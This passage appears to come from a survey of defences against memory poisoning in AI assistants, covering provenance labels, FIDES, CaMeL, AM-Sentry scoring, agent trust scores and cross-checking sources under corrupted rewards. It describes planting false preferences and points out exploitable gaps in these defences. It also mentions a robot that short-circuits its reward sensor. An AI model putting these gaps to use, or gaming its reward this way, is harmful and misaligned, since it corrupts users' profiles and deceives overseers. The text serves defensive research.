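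Two of the researchers' choices make the security result look better than a deployed system's might. They marked as untrusted every type of field that an AgentDojo attack used, so no attack came through a mislabeled field. A company would have to label its data without knowing the attacks in advance. The researchers also didn't count attacks that changed only the text of an answer. This is reasonable for a system that protects actions, but a false statement about what a user likes may change only an answer.

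FIDES also has an exception that would be unsafe for preferences. It can give the planning model the answer to a yes-or-no question about untrusted text, because a single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. But "Does the user prefer Brand X?" is a yes-or-no question, so the exception would let in a false preference. To protect a user's profile, an assistant would have to keep the untrusted label on even a yes-or-no answer. The researchers left this exception out of the AgentDojo tests.

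CaMeL, another system of this kind, also leaves the language model unchanged. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes it as a software layer that checks each tool call against the origin of its data. CaMeL expresses the agent's plans in a restricted form of Python, which is convenient for developers. But the paper argues that features inherited from Python make it hard to analyse a plan in advance and to guarantee where information can go. It recommends a language designed for such guarantees.

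### Scoring a source instead of tracking it

Other defences score each memory partly by its source and store it if the score is good enough. This can keep the assistant more useful than a strict rule would, but the result depends on how the designers weigh the source against the other factors.

Torres and colleagues designed a defence called AM-Sentry for office assistants with a memory. Without it, the assistants stored about 98% of the false emails and invitations, and the average rate at which these changed later behaviour was about 60%. The simplest version of AM-Sentry asks a language model whether a memory would be useful. The next version has the model score four things between 0 and 1: how identifiable the origin is ($o$), how reliable the information is ($r$), how much influence this type of statement could have ($t$), and how useful it is ($u$). It then calculates

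$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t\,(1 - o)$$

and stores the memory if the usefulness $U$ is above 0.4 and the vulnerability $V$ is below 0.6. The paper's scoring guide implies the following values of $V$. Only those in bold are high enough for rejection.

| Type of statement | From a colleague | From a client | From an untrusted sender | From an unknown source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.20 | 0.50 | **0.80** | **1.00** |
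| Way of working | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.56 | **0.70** |
| Preference | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Contact details | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Fact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A preference can never be rejected because of its vulnerability, whoever supplied it. "Prefers Brand X" would enter memory even from an unknown source with the lowest reliability if the model rated it essential, because $U$ would be 0.6. This may help explain why this version still let through at least 70% of the false memories on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

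The strictest version uses a seven-point checklist and a second language model that looks for signs that the first was manipulated. It reduced the share of false memories stored to an average of 15% on three of the four models, but still let through 77% on the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a check when memories are retrieved brought the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour below 12% on the first three models and to 20% on Llama.

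In the tests, the rules made the agents only slightly less useful to honest users. The researchers gave the agents a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, then set them questions and tasks. The strictest settings lowered the match between A-Mem's answers and the correct ones by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A-Mem was one of five memory systems tested. The performance of ExpeL, an agent that remembers past plans rather than facts, fell more as the rules became stricter.

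The checklist is harder to apply to preferences. It rejects a memory outright if the model thinks it could change the agent's behaviour too much, but every useful preference changes behaviour. The model also has to judge where a memory came from, so it might score a message that sounds like the user as if the user had written it. Labels attached by the mail software would be harder to fake. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and tested the defence only against attackers who didn't know about it, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

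*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system that several AI agents can share on one computer. Each memory records which agent created it, how that agent connected, how trusted the agent was at the time, and every later change. Agents gain trust through consistent behaviour and lose it when, for example, they contradict earlier memories. An agent whose trust falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete anything.

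In Bhardwaj's own simulations, harmless agents ended with an average trust score of about 0.95, while an agent that wrote false memories ended with 0.05. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations before turning hostile fell to 0.25. No harmless agent lost access. Bhardwaj gives no figures for how many false memories were stored or changed an answer.

The rule Bhardwaj tested also differs from the one the paper describes. In the test, an agent starts with a trust score of 0.667, which then follows the proportion of its good and bad behaviour. Under the described rule, it starts at 1 and loses at most 0.03 for each offence, with later offences counting for less. An agent that wrote only content that the system flagged would have to do so 27 times before losing access, but a single memory is enough to plant a false preference.

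Trust scores for agents also don't show where information originally came from. If a reliable email assistant reads a hostile message and stores its contents, the record names only the assistant, which has a high trust score. The record would have to name the message as well.

### When several sources can correct each other

An assistant with good records of where its evidence came from can compare sources. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out when comparing sources is certain to reveal the truth. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. If the robot can learn the shower's value only while standing in it, nothing will contradict the faulty reading, but the robot may discover the error if it can also ask someone in the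 kitchen.

Let $O(s)$ be the set of situations from which the robot can learn the true value of situation $s$. Some situations may be known to be safe, meaning that everything the robot learns there is correct. Of the others, at most $q$ are corrupt. The robot can learn every true value if, for each $s$, at least one of these conditions holds:

$$O(s) \text{ includes a safe situation} \qquad \text{or} \qquad |O(s)| > 2q$$

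The robot must also be able to reach all these situations, and the correct reports must agree exactly. The condition on the number of reports ensures that the true ones form a majority. If one report may be false, three are enough, because at least two will be true and will agree. If two may be false, the robot needs five.

Fewer reports are enough if they agree. Suppose a robot is told in each of two situations that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, and that at most one of the situations is corrupt. If these values were wrong, both situations would have to be corrupt, so the robot can accept them. A robot that learns each situation's value only while in that situation would still have three possibilities: 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1.

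Without some limit on corruption, no amount of data helps. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each possible world with another where every reward is reversed and the corruption hides the reversal. The robot sees the same thing in both worlds, so a strategy that earns high reward in one earns low reward in the other. Whatever strategy the robot uses, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible strategy.

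For the user who may or may not prefer Brand X, the "situations" could be her conversations, her receipts and a web page. If at most one is false, the assistant can go with the majority. But three pages owned by the same company count as one source, and the assistant can recognise this only if its labels identify the owner. If each source has a 10% chance of being false, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time when the sources are independent, but 10% of the time when one company controls all three.

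Cross-checking would make an assistant slow to learn, because many preferences have only one source. A user who has said once that she dislikes coriander shouldn't have to show it in two other ways. The condition on safe sources is more practical here, because one answer is enough if the assistant can ask her through a channel that nobody else controls.

The theory also fits faulty sensors better than it fits people. A user's receipts and remarks can disagree without anyone lying, for instance because Brand X was on sale. The assistant seldom knows $q$, and a third party who finds out how many sources the assistant compares can try to corrupt one more than it allows for.

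Everitt and colleagues suggest a fallback for an agent that has no second source. The agent chooses at random among the options whose reported value is above a threshold, instead of always taking the highest. If at most 0.1% of situations are corrupt and good ones are common, it loses at most 6% of the maximum reward per step on average, whereas an agent that always takes the best-looking option could lose nearly all of it. A shopping assistant could similarly vary its choice among several well-rated drinks, so that one false rating wouldn't decide every order. But a user with a favourite would get it less often.

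### When the label is wrong or missing

A label usually names an account, and someone other than the account's owner may be using it. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trustworthy, and Torres and colleagues that accounts are secure. If an attacker takes over a colleague's email, the version of AM-Sentry with four scores gives the attacker's instructions a vulnerability of only 0.20. An attacker who takes over the user's own account can state false preferences and then confirm them. The assistant could ask for confirmation on another device before it changes anything important, which would take an honest user perhaps half a minute each time.

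Shared devices cause a similar problem even when nobody has stolen anything. If two housemates use one smart speaker, the correct label for a spoken request may be {owner, housemate}. Asking through the speaker for confirmation of a preference doesn't help, because either housemate could answer. The assistant could keep a household profile for things like shared meals, and accept personal preferences only from each person's phone. A housemate without a phone nearby would then get less personalized service.

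Text that a user pastes into a conversation can also get the wrong label. FIDES normally treats the user's message as trusted, so an article she pastes in for a summary would count as her own words. An app can often detect pasting and label the text "pasted, author unknown". But she might also paste something she wrote herself, such as a CV. The assistant could then ask once whether the whole document describes her, which is less tedious than asking about every line.

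Summaries can lose a label or make it useless. If a separate memory manager never sees the original document, software has to pass the label along to it. Even if the software does this perfectly, a summary of 50 emails may have 50 possible authors, and a strict profile would reject everything in it. Storing each statement with its own label avoids this, but requires more storage and processing. Štorek and colleagues consider the overhead of keeping full logs for coding assistants prohibitive, though they think methods for tracing computer break-ins could reduce it.

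Physical objects usually have no label showing who put them where they are. A household robot can record who it sees moving the pans, but it has to label anything that moved in its absence "unknown". If it refuses to learn from unknown sources, it can't learn anything from the state of the house on its first day, because people arranged everything before it arrived. It could instead use evidence from unknown sources only for choices that are easy to reverse, such as where to put a pan.

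Finally, a label can be correct and still leave the assistant with a false belief. When someone secretly blocks the direct path to the shop, the robot correctly records that the owner walked past the lake. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar difficulty, in which a robot always sees a person act as if she wants to stay in a certain place. The robot would see the same thing whether she wants to stay or it misperceives her actions there, and it can't learn about her preference from anywhere else. If it is misperceiving her but considers that unlikely, it draws the wrong conclusion and keeps acting on it.

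To guard against this, an origin record would have to include who acted and under what conditions. A shopping assistant could store which products were on display when the user chose. The robot could store "walked past the lake, direct path not checked", and add a love of the lake to the owner's profile only after seeing her choose that route while the direct path was open.
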